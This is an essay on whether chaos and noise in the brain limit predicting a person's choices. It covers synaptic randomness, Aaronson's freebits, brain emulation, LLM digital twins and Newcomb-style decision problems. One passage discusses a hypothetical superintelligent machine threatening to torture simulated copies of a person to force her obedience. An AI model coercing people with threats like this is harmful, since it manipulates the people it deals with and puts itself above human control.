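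Noise makes the problem worse. As in Nolte's circuit, chance helps to determine whether a spike that reaches a synapse releases any neurotransmitter. If each of the 164 trillion synapses in Ruth's neocortex receives one spike a second, there are 164 trillion of these chance outcomes every second. The scan could in principle record the probability of release at each synapse, but not the outcomes, because they have not happened yet. So even the extra 0.7 seconds would be available only in a brain without noise. The simulator could scan Ruth repeatedly during the night, but each new scan would make her spikes predictable for only another fraction of a second.

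### Whether better instruments could remove the randomness

Some apparent randomness has causes that researchers have not measured. In the zebrafish, these include smells, touches, and slow changes in how easily a neuron fires. Better instruments could turn these into known inputs, but that is harder to do for the release of neurotransmitter. When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium ions enter and may bind to proteins that hold small packets of neurotransmitter ready. If enough ions bind in time, a packet empties into the gap between the cells. Whether that happens depends on thermal motion, the constant jostling of molecules.

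In classical physics, thermal motion is deterministic, and it seems random only because nobody can follow so many molecules. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could follow them without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, and illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches molecules approach a gate between two containers of gas. By letting only some of them through, the demon makes one gas hotter and the other colder without doing work, which the second law forbids.

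The second law of thermodynamics does not rule out scanning every atom in a brain, though it makes such a scan energy-intensive. Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett showed that Maxwell's demon can measure molecules without breaking the law, provided that it eventually expends energy to erase its records. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, so if a scan used 100 bits for each, erasing the record would take at least 3 × 10⁷ joules, roughly the energy in a litre of petrol.

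A more serious obstacle is that measuring an atom disturbs it. Locating an atom to within its own width takes radiation with a wavelength about that short, and each photon of that radiation carries thousands of times the energy of a chemical bond. Gentler methods might exist, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would still limit their precision. Molecules in a liquid also collide trillions of times a second, and each collision multiplies the error, as in Poincaré's gas. A prediction of a single molecule's motion would fail in well under a billionth of a second. Quantum uncertainty therefore helps to determine which calcium ions bind, even if neurons don't depend on any special quantum effects.

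On the standard view of quantum mechanics, nothing anyone could know beforehand determines the outcome of such an event. Some interpretations are deterministic, but even under those, no observer could get the information needed to predict the outcome. The randomness at synapses is therefore probably irreducible for any observer, whether or not the world is deterministic.

Microscopic randomness may still have no effect on a larger scale. AI Impacts gives the example of the light-sensitive rods in the human eye, which can respond to a single photon (a particle of light). The retina apparently sends no signal to the brain until close to ten photons have arrived, so most stray responses don't reach the brain. Quantum effects seem to help some birds sense the earth's magnetic field, but AI Impacts knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain.

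### Aaronson's argument

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers whether physics might prevent anyone from calculating even the odds of a person's choices. Ordinary quantum randomness does not rule out that calculation. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probabilities exactly. If Ruth were random only in that way, a simulator could still calculate the exact probability of each choice she might make. Aaronson is interested in Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where nobody can justify any particular probability.

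Aaronson speculates that such uncertainty could date from the beginning of the universe. The known laws of physics describe how a quantum state changes, but not which state the universe started in. Some photons left over from the Big Bang may have travelled ever since without leaving any record of their exact state. He calls a quantum bit with such an unknowable state a *freebit*. If one of these photons reached Ruth and altered a single molecule in her brain, and her brain amplified the change into a different choice, nobody could have calculated the odds of that choice beforehand.

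Nobody could have copied the freebit either, because of the no-cloning theorem. Let *s* be the overlap between two quantum states, which is 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart and 1 if they are identical. No quantum process that acts on an isolated system can change the overlap. But if a machine turned each state into two copies of itself, the overlap between the pairs would be *s* × *s*, so the machine would work for both states only if *s* = *s*², which is true only when *s* is 0 or 1. No machine can therefore reliably copy an unknown state that might be either of two partly overlapping ones. If a person's choices depend on such states, an exact copy of her is impossible.

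Aaronson's proposal needs the brain only to amplify small events, not to work as a quantum computer. It is therefore not refuted by the usual objection to quantum theories of the mind, that the brain is too warm and wet for delicate quantum states to last. But it does need freebits to reach the brain often enough to affect choices, and nobody has shown that they do. Every synapse already has plenty of thermal noise, and a forecaster who treated a freebit's effects as more of that noise might never notice a difference. Aaronson accepts that there would be little reason to believe in freebits if a machine learned to give consistently accurate odds for people's choices.

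The argument about copying depends on whether the details that cannot be copied matter. Thermal motion constantly scrambles the exact quantum state of Ruth's brain, yet she remains the same person with the same memories. A copy might need only what survives the scrambling. Aaronson points out that we can copy a computer program without copying the state of every electron, because the computer is built so that its ones and zeros do not depend on such details. He leaves open whether the brain also has a layer that does not depend on them.

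Another objection is that unpredictability is easy to get, since a programmer could make a program unpredictable by having it consult the movements of a gerbil in a box. Aaronson replies that the program and the gerbil are separate, so anyone could copy the program without the gerbil. In a brain, the part that thinks may also be the part that is unpredictable. If the two can be separated, the no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent copying what matters about Ruth.

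### Emulating Ruth without predicting her

A whole brain emulation of Ruth could be faithful to her and still make different choices. Suppose that, if the night could be rerun many times from her exact state at midnight, she would take the job at home in 70% of the reruns. A flawless emulation would also choose that job in 70% of its runs. But the random events in the computer would be independent of those in her brain, so the probability that a single run matched her actual choice would be only

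0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A friend who guessed that Ruth would stay at home would be right 70% of the time. The simulator could match that accuracy by running the emulation many times and choosing the more common answer. An atom-for-atom copy of Ruth would agree with her no more often than a single run would, so a mismatch in one run would not be a fault in the emulation.

For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that an emulation be allowed to differ from the original brain as much as the brain differs from itself when the same situation is repeated. Researchers can apply this test to a zebrafish by showing it the same flash many times. They could also apply it to Ruth's responses to a flash, but not to her choice between two jobs, because she will make that choice only once.

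AI Impacts claims that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop modelling the original's behaviour within a second. This is probably true of the exact pattern of spikes, but it is too strong a claim about behaviour, because people often do the same thing with very different patterns of spikes. AI Impacts and Heninger and Johnson also make the bolder claim that chaos could make whole brain emulation itself far harder or even impossible.

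A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argues that a program working on the same principles as the brain could use a random number generator in place of chaos. Something systematic must explain how people can travel to the moon and survive in Antarctica, the commenter says, and chaos cannot be the explanation because the details it produces have no predictable use beyond that of random numbers. The commenter agrees that chaos matters for forecasting one person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but thinks nobody should have expected to do that.

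Nolte's simulated circuit already uses random numbers in place of the molecules at each synapse. This works only if the probability of release is right at every moment. A synapse that has just released neurotransmitter has less of it left, so its next release is less likely. Standard models account for this by tracking the remaining supply.

Chaotic activity can also have a structure that pure randomness lacks. According to AI Impacts, neurons in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smell normally fire chaotically. When the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, they settle into a regular rhythm that differs for each smell. A random number generator could not replace those neurons, but a simulation of them could also be chaotic and settle into the same rhythms. It would need random numbers only for the small disturbances that the chaos amplifies.

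The remaining problem is whether the brain has a scale at which all finer detail averages out, a property Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. If it has no such scale, they wrote, "no method with a finite-size cutoff would achieve emulation". Heninger and Johnson suspect that there may be none. They argue that if a neuron is itself chaotic, a simple model of it may not be good enough, and the simulator then has to model its proteins. If a protein amplifies still smaller uncertainties, the simulator may need quantum calculations of the protein's atoms.

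However, an emulation may be able to omit fine detail even if its effects do not average out completely. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 ion channels, tiny pores in its surface, and each is open half the time at random. The share that is open will typically be within half a percentage point of 50%. This variation rarely matters much, but when the neuron is close to its threshold, it can determine whether the neuron spikes. Even then, the model does not have to track all 10,000 channels, because a single random number of the right size can represent their combined effect.

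Finer detail is necessary only if it changes the odds in a way that the larger-scale variables do not capture. For instance, if a neuron can switch between steady firing and bursts, the model also needs a variable for the neuron's current mode, and the odds of a switch. Emulation would become impossible only if those odds depended on some smaller detail, whose odds depended on a smaller one still, and so on down to the atoms. Nobody has shown or ruled out that the brain is like this.

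Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring the wiring, activity and chemistry of the same individual worms, flies and zebrafish to find out which details a faithful model needs. If adding proteins to a model of a fish's neurons did not bring the model's statistics closer to those of the real fish, that would be evidence that a model at the level of neurons is detailed enough, at least for fish.

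## Predicting people from their past answers instead of their neurons

A friend guessing which job Ruth will take would think about what she has said and done before, not about her neurons. Researchers now automate this with a *digital twin*, usually a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) given a record of one person's answers and instructed to reply as that person would.

To build a twin, researchers interview someone or have her fill in long questionnaires, then put some of her answers into the model's prompt, which is the text it works from. They test the twin by asking it the questions whose answers they left out, and score it by how closely its replies match hers.

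This procedure relies on a person's attitudes changing slowly and tending to be correlated, so her views on religion and family are some guide to her views on politics. It doesn't require the state of her brain. A twin makes a statistical prediction, like the forecast that July will be warmer than January. Chaos in the brain limits that prediction only where small differences in the brain change what a person thinks or does.

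### What a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, then had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 answer the rest as each participant. The table shows how often different methods picked the participant's exact answer.

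| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin given survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given both | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is the participants' *test-retest consistency*, how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this figure. The first version of the study, which used an older model, reported that the interview-based twins were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. With the newer model, the ratio is 87% for the interview alone and 92% for the interview and survey together. But always choosing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person, achieves 75%.

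The interview still improves accuracy by about ten percentage points over that guess. Some of the gain is retrieval, since the interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten. For another four in ten, they contain information the model can reason from. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A small part of each interview is enough for most of the benefit. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

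### How a twin can be accurate and tell nobody apart

Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question. A predictor that predicts yes for everyone is right 80% of the time but cannot tell any of them apart. A second predictor predicts yes for 70 of the people who answered yes and 10 of those who answered no, and predicts no for the other 20. It is also right 80% of the time, but it partly distinguishes between individuals, because half of the people for whom it predicts no did answer no, compared with a fifth of the whole group.

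These two predictors differ in how their predictions correlate with people's answers. Correlation is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the answers, and 0 when there is no such relation. The second predictor's correlation is 0.375. The first predictor's is undefined because its predictions never vary. A third predictor that said no for 20 people chosen at random would produce a realistic mix of answers, but it would be right only 68% of the time on average, with a correlation of about zero.

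The best-known public test of digital twins shows the same gap between accuracy and correlation. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a survey that asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions in four waves, taking each person about two and a half hours. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the basic twins built from these answers were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the participants' test-retest consistency. Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 83%.

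Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. The twins were 74.8% accurate. The same model was 74.6% accurate when given only a person's demographics, and 73.4% accurate when given no personal information. Random answers were 62.9% accurate. The correlation between twins and people, calculated for each outcome and then averaged, was only 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the model with no personal information.

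Personal data therefore improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their feeling of having no control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5, which are also each off by one point but put the two people in the right order.

Twins can also reproduce the average result of an experiment without capturing anything about individuals. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the predictions among the participants would not change the average. In their reconstruction of 12 behavioural studies, twins could match the average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average.

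Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared twins' predictions with the average answer that other participants gave to the same question. The average was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On Toubia's original survey questions, it reached 92.6% of the participants' own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins. A score of nearly 90% therefore does not show that a twin captures what is specific to the person it represents.

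Park and colleagues' twins did better than that, beating the most common answer by up to 13.5 points. They used a more recent model and predicted answers to a survey whose questions about religion, politics and family are closely related to one another and to the interviews. In their new studies, Peng and colleagues often asked about unfamiliar situations, where a person's earlier answers may be little help in predicting the response.

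*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years and covers topics such as work, family, time use and household equipment. On 183 held-out questions, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the average correlation in the American studies. The choice of questions may also help explain this strong result, since answers about a person's job and household often follow from their other answers. The model was more accurate when given the raw list of past questions and answers than when given a written portrait, and each further batch of answers helped less than the one before.

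An average score can also hide failures with unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four language models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate than a guess based on how people in general score. The models did best with people who scored near the middle on a trait, where a guess near the average is close to correct, and often failed with those at one or both extremes. Giving the models more posts did not reliably help. If Ruth were exceptionally adventurous, such a twin might underestimate this and wrongly predict that she would stay at home.

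Training a model on people's answers can make its predictions vary as much as real answers do without making them right. Ahn and colleagues examined one such model. After the training, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it became worse at predicting how particular people differed from the average. It had become somewhat more like the third predictor, which predicts "no" for the right number of people but picks them at random.

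### Why agreeing with oneself is not the limit

It is tempting to treat test-retest consistency as a ceiling, on the reasoning that nobody could predict a person better than she predicts herself. But suppose someone answers yes to a question with a probability of 0.9 each time, independently of what she said before. The probability that she gives the same answer twice is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

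A predictor who always says yes is right 90% of the time, which is 110% of the rate at which the person gives the same answer twice. The predictor does better because a second answer contains fresh noise that a good prediction leaves out. For the same reason, a friend who always guessed the more likely job did better than a single run of a flawless emulation of Ruth.

The true ceiling can be higher than the test-retest figure, but only by a limited amount. Let *m* be the probability of a person's most likely answer. If nothing indicates in advance which answer she will give on a particular day, no predictor can be right more often than *m*. Her chance of repeating herself, *a*, is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible answers. This sum is at least *m*², because that is one of its terms. It is at most *m*, because each squared probability is no larger than *m* times the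 probability itself, and the probabilities add up to 1. So

*a* ≤ *m* ≤ √*a*

The same limits hold for averages over many people and questions. Park and colleagues found a consistency of 79.5%, which puts the highest possible accuracy between 79.5% and 89.2%. It is at the bottom of this range if people are either certain of an answer or equally likely to give any of several, and near the top if everyone has a usual answer and occasionally gives another. The best twins' accuracy of 72.8% is therefore between 82% and 92% of the highest possible.

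This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent and that nothing about the person has changed. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which makes her look more consistent than she is. If she has changed her mind between the two, she looks less consistent, although both answers were sincere. Human retest figures include such real changes of opinion, so *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats them as a lower bound on reliability.

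Under the usual assumptions, there is an exact limit on how closely predictions can correlate with people's answers. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses a standard result from psychological test theory, that the correlation between a noisy score and the true value behind it is the square root of the score's reliability. If people's answers on two occasions have a correlation of 0.61, a predictor who knew everyone's settled views could reach a correlation of at most 0.78 with their answers.

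### How much of the error is noise

Asking people the same questions twice also lets researchers estimate how much of a twin's error was unavoidable. Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that Toubia's participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. For each question, they calculated how far each person's answer was above or below the average. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable between the two occasions, and the remaining 39% changed.

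The twins' predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation, or about a twelfth of the stable part, and even the best version accounted for only a tenth of the stable part. Most of what they missed was therefore stable variation rather than noise. It consisted largely of attitudes to particular questions, such as liking jazz but disliking coriander, rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of these attitudes, while the twin captured about 10%.

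A twin can miss a stable attitude because its record of the person contains no clue to it, or because the model fails to use the clue. Both seem to happen. An ordinary statistical regression using the same records accounted for about 15% of the variation, three times as much as the twins. The comparison is not quite fair, since the regression was also trained on other people's answers to the questions it was predicting, but it shows that the records held information the language model had not used. Even the regression left three-quarters of the stable part unexplained, and much of that may not be in the records.

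Some of the error comes from people's own inconsistency. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) compared twins with people on 68 of the repeated questions and found that the twins tended to do worse on questions where people agreed less with their own earlier answers (a correlation of 0.62).

Language models can also make people seem more predictable than they are. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini's answers were more closely tied to the characteristics in a person's description than real people's answers were to the same characteristics. Noise in human answers could explain the whole difference only if it made up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical answer, about twice the share that Ahn and colleagues found in their survey. A twin of Ruth whose description says she is close to her family might predict that she would refuse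 every job abroad, while the real Ruth would also consider other things.

### Choices instead of opinions

Ruth's decision has consequences, unlike most survey answers. The economic games in Park and colleagues' study are a little closer to her situation because participants could win real money. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else, and in others players decide whether to trust or cooperate. Choices were scored on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an average error of 0.28. The twins' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29, and adding the interview did not help. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by only 0.21.

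The participants were thus fairly consistent in these games, but the twins did not capture this consistency. The twins' choices were also closer than real people's to those that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values a person expresses, but not how she acts on them when money or her reputation is at stake.

Another approach is to train a model directly on people's choices. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a language model trained on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that it improved predictions for people whose data it had not seen and also worked on new tasks. This shows that choices in experiments have regularities that hold across people and situations, and that a model can learn them without data about the brain.

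A model can predict how people choose in general without predicting how one person differs from the rest. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for their twins, it performed worse than an ordinary GPT model. They caution that the cause may be the older model Centaur is built on or the unfamiliar format of their questions. In a later test by Centaur's developers, which Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe, giving an ordinary chatbot a description of the person did not improve its predictions of individual choices.

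### Predicting how a life turns out

Most twin studies predict what a person thinks at about the time she supplies the data. Predicting what will happen to her years later is harder. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. The challenge used data from a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth. 160 teams of researchers received thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

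The predictions were poor. The score was *R*², the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for, where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The teams used many different methods but tended to make large errors about the same families, which suggests that the data limited their accuracy more than the methods did.

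To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, and published the results in 2024 as *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. Their explanation divides the error of a prediction into two parts. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the recorded facts, *f*(*X*) the prediction that a team makes from them, and *g*(*X*) the average outcome among all families with those facts, which is the best prediction the facts allow. Then

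average of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = average of (*Y* − *g*(*X*))² + average of (*g*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))²

The last term is learning error, which data from more families and better methods can reduce. The term before it is irreducible error, which remains even with the best possible method because families with identical records still turn out differently.

"Irreducible" here means that the error can't be reduced using those particular facts. Suppose that half the children with a certain record end up with a grade average of 2 and half with 3. The best prediction is 2.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. If the difference depends on whether a child has a teacher who takes an interest in her, the error disappears once researchers record this.

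Lundberg and colleagues conclude that we should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms. But neither study shows that chaos is the cause. Some of the missing facts already existed when the children were nine, and others came from later events. If a parent fell ill when the child was twelve, a survey at age nine could not have recorded the illness, though a medical test might have given some warning of it.

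### Chaos or missing information

If extra information about people improves predictions, some of the earlier error came from missing information. If it does not, chaos is only one possible reason, because researchers may have collected irrelevant facts or their model may have been unable to use the facts it had. The interviews that improved Park and colleagues' predictions of survey answers did not improve their predictions of the economic games, even though the players' consistency shows that better predictions were possible.

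Repeated measurement can help identify another source of error, noise in the facts themselves. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) proposes a test for medical prediction that would also suit digital twins. If noisy measurements limit predictions, averaging several measurements of the same thing should improve the predictions by an amount researchers can calculate beforehand. For example, if 61% of the variation in a single answer is stable and the noise is independent each time, the figure rises to 76% for the average of two answers and 86% for the average of four. If predictions improve less than expected, something else is causing errors.

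None of this isolates the effect of chaos in the brain. The 39% of variation that changed between occasions in Ahn and colleagues' analysis includes misread questions, slips of the finger, passing moods and real changes of mind, as well as any answers changed by random neural spikes. Someone who knew how each participant had slept might have predicted part of this variation. The 39% is therefore a generous estimate of how much momentary chance of any kind could have affected these answers. It isn't a strict upper limit, because a person may remember an answer she first gave at random and repeat it.

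The stable 61% cannot be due to noise in the brain at the moment of answering, because that noise would have been different four weeks later. Chance may have produced some of these attitudes long ago, as when Ruth's choice of chair at a conference dinner left her wanting to work abroad. But by the time a researcher interviews her, she can report that preference, and a twin can use it without simulating how it arose. The only chance events that interfere with the prediction are those between the interview and the moment being predicted. This is one reason why forecasting a life six years ahead is so much harder than filling in a missing survey answer.

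To separate chaos from the other sources of momentary change, researchers would need to put people in the same situation many times, record everything else that might matter, and see whether some variation remained unexplained however much they measured. They would then have to trace that variation to activity in the brain. This might be possible for button presses in a laboratory, but not for a choice between two jobs, because a person makes that choice once and remembers it afterwards.

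We also learn little from the twin studies about how predictable people are when they are most undecided. The scores are averages over many questions, most of which people answer fairly consistently, so a twin could score well and still fail completely on the few where a person is almost evenly split between answers. A twin might correctly predict that Ruth is ambitious, cautious with money and close to her sister, and still have no better than even odds of predicting which contract she will sign.

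## Imperfect predictors in decision theory, and people who try to be unpredictable

A forecast that is right only slightly more often than a coin toss can still affect what a person ought to do. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and Nozick (1969) presented to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

Suppose Ruth sits in front of two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. Ruth knows all this and is extremely confident, but not certain, that the prediction is right.

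| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Ruth takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Ruth gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the predictor expected. But people who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

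Evidential decision theory tells Ruth to treat her own choice as evidence of what the predictor did, and to compare what she can expect to win given each choice. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever she chooses, one box is better when

1,000,000*p* > 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000

which simplifies to *p* > 0.5005. An accuracy of 50.05% is therefore enough. At 60%, about what the brain scanner achieved for button presses, one box is worth $600,000 on average and both are worth $401,000.

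Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives a general formula for the threshold, (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the smaller prize divided by the larger one. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the threshold rises to 75%, and with $900,000 it rises to 95%. A limit on prediction could therefore matter when the two prizes are close in value, but it hardly matters in the standard version.

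The accuracy in Lewis's formula is the average of the predictor's chance of being right if Ruth takes one box and its chance of being right if she takes both. If 80% of people take one box, a predictor that always predicts one box is right 80% of the time, but its accuracy by Lewis's measure is only 50%. Ruth loses nothing by taking both boxes, since this predictor puts the million in every opaque box.

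Lewis regards simulation as the ideal way to predict a choice. He also points out that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect the prediction. A simulator in Newcomb's problem would therefore not have to run faster than Ruth's brain, but it would still have to deal with noise.

Suppose a flawless emulation of Ruth determines what goes into the box, and each of them takes one box with a probability of 70%. If Ruth knows about the 70%, she should take both boxes. Her own choice gives her no further evidence about the emulation's, so the million is there with a probability of 70% whatever she does. This holds even though noise, as with the job offers, leaves them agreeing 58% of the time, which seems to be above the threshold.

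Now suppose Ruth does not know her own odds. She thinks it equally likely that she is someone who takes one box 90% of the time and someone who does so 10% of the time. Choosing one box is then evidence that she is the first kind of person, and so that the emulation chose one box too. The probability that the emulation agrees with her, whichever she chooses, is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Taking one box is now worth $820,000 on average, and taking both is worth $181,000. Noise makes the emulation less reliable, but its choice is still linked to Ruth's through the disposition they share. The link disappears only if she learns nothing new about that disposition from her choice.

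The predictor will have the most trouble with people who are nearly undecided. The forum post *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* describes a thought experiment in which the transparent box starts with one cent and the amount slowly rises to $100 million. At some point almost anyone will switch from taking one box to taking both, and near that point noise may determine the choice.

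Some versions of the story require an impossible predictor. Leslie (1991) imagines someone who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and the predictor has foreseen every choice. A predictor might do quite well against someone who only tries to choose at random in his head. But if a fair and truly unpredictable random source had settled 100 of those choices, the chance of predicting them all correctly would be about one in 10³⁰.

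### Why causal decision theorists take both boxes

Causal decision theorists object to treating the choice as evidence. They think Ruth should consider only what her choice can cause, and it cannot change what is already in the box. Let *q* be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, and the predictor's accuracy does not appear in the calculation.

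The argument is the same if the predictor is certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that, on this view, someone who takes one box is certain to get a million but would still have done better by taking both. Causal theorists answer the objection that people who take one box end up richer by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational choices. They can also accept that it is rational to train oneself beforehand to take one box, because that may affect the prediction, while holding that the choice itself is irrational.

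Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend taking both boxes but reject the principle of causal dominance on which the usual argument depends, and argue on other grounds. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. Facts about the brain will not settle this dispute, because even if chaos limited every predictor to 60% accuracy, evidential theorists would still take one box and causal theorists would still take both.

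### Threats against copies of a person

Some other thought experiments rely on copying a person instead of predicting her. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the earth from a base on the moon. A message he knows to be truthful says that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him, put it in a replica of the base, and given it the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless it does what would count as surrendering if Dr. Evil did it. Dr. Evil cares only about himself, but he can't tell whether he is the original.

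Elga argues that a man who knows he has been duplicated should think it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate. In his argument, researchers duplicate a man named Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. Let *a* be the probability that Al, on waking, should give to being the original. He should then give probability 0.1*a* to the coin having landed heads and his being the original, and 0.9(1 − *a*) to the coin having landed tails and his being the duplicate.

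In a variant, the researchers let only the original wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%. The ratio of heads to tails must therefore be one to nine:

0.1*a* / (0.9(1 − *a*)) = 1/9

This is true only if *a* is one half. The disputed step is that waking tells him nothing about the coin, because someone already confident that he was the original would take waking as a sign of heads. Weatherson objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that Elga's principle confuses risk, where a person has odds to go by, with uncertainty, where she has none.

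AI Impacts discusses a case in which a superintelligent machine threatens to torture a large number of simulated copies of a person unless she obeys. If there were a million copies, and she was equally likely to be the original or any one of them, her chance of being the original would be less than one in a million. AI Impacts thinks chaos weakens the threat, because the machine would have to make copies so good that she could not tell whether she was one.

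Chaos after the copying does little to weaken the threat. The copies must share the person's memories and feel as she does when she hears the threat, but they do not have to make the same choice. Dr. Evil's enemies do not need to predict him, because what they do to the duplicate depends on what the duplicate does. Small differences also would not tell a copy whether she is the copy or the original. If noise made one copy feel an itch that the original did not, the itch would not help her unless she knew which of them had it.

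Making such a copy is the harder task. Nobody can scan a living person's memories or build a working emulation from them, and the threat is empty if nobody ever can. A person may also protect herself by never giving in to such threats. The machine then has nothing to gain from threatening her, and it doesn't need a detailed simulation of her brain to find that out.

### Cooperating without communication

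*Acausal trade* is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, but who each predict what the other will do. Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma is a simple case. Two people in separate rooms are each offered $1,000. If one declines, the other receives $1,000,000. Each is better off accepting the $1,000 whatever the other does, but both are better off if both decline than if both accept.

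Lewis argues that this is two Newcomb problems side by side, with each person's choice serving as an imperfect prediction of the other's. If the two people are alike, one who declines the thousand has evidence that the other will too. Evidential theory again recommends declining once the average reliability is above 50.05%. Lewis would take the thousand however alike they were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, by contrast, treats the decision-maker as a computation whose result may be correlated with another's, and so recommends taking one box and cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma.

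AI Impacts argues that chaos makes acausal trade harder, because each party must reliably predict that the other will keep its side of the bargain. That would limit such trades to behaviour that chaos does not determine. AI Impacts makes an exception for trades and norms that do not require a detailed model of the other party.

The exception may cover most of the plausible cases. Two people who both keep promises, or who reason about such problems in the same way, can predict each other well even though their neural spikes have nothing in common. Lewis says that even a poor replica may have some predictive power. But he notes that the evidential case for cooperating fails if what the two people share is a tendency to choose at random.

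How good the coarse model has to be depends on the profit from the trade. Suppose each party can give up something worth *c* to provide the other with something worth *b*. On the evidential calculation, giving is worthwhile only if

(probability that the other gives, if I give) − (probability that the other gives, if I do not) > *c*/*b*

With Lewis's amounts, the trade is worth attempting if the difference is more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the gift is worth only twice what it costs, the difference must be more than 50 percentage points, and a moderate amount of noise could mean the trade isn't worth attempting.

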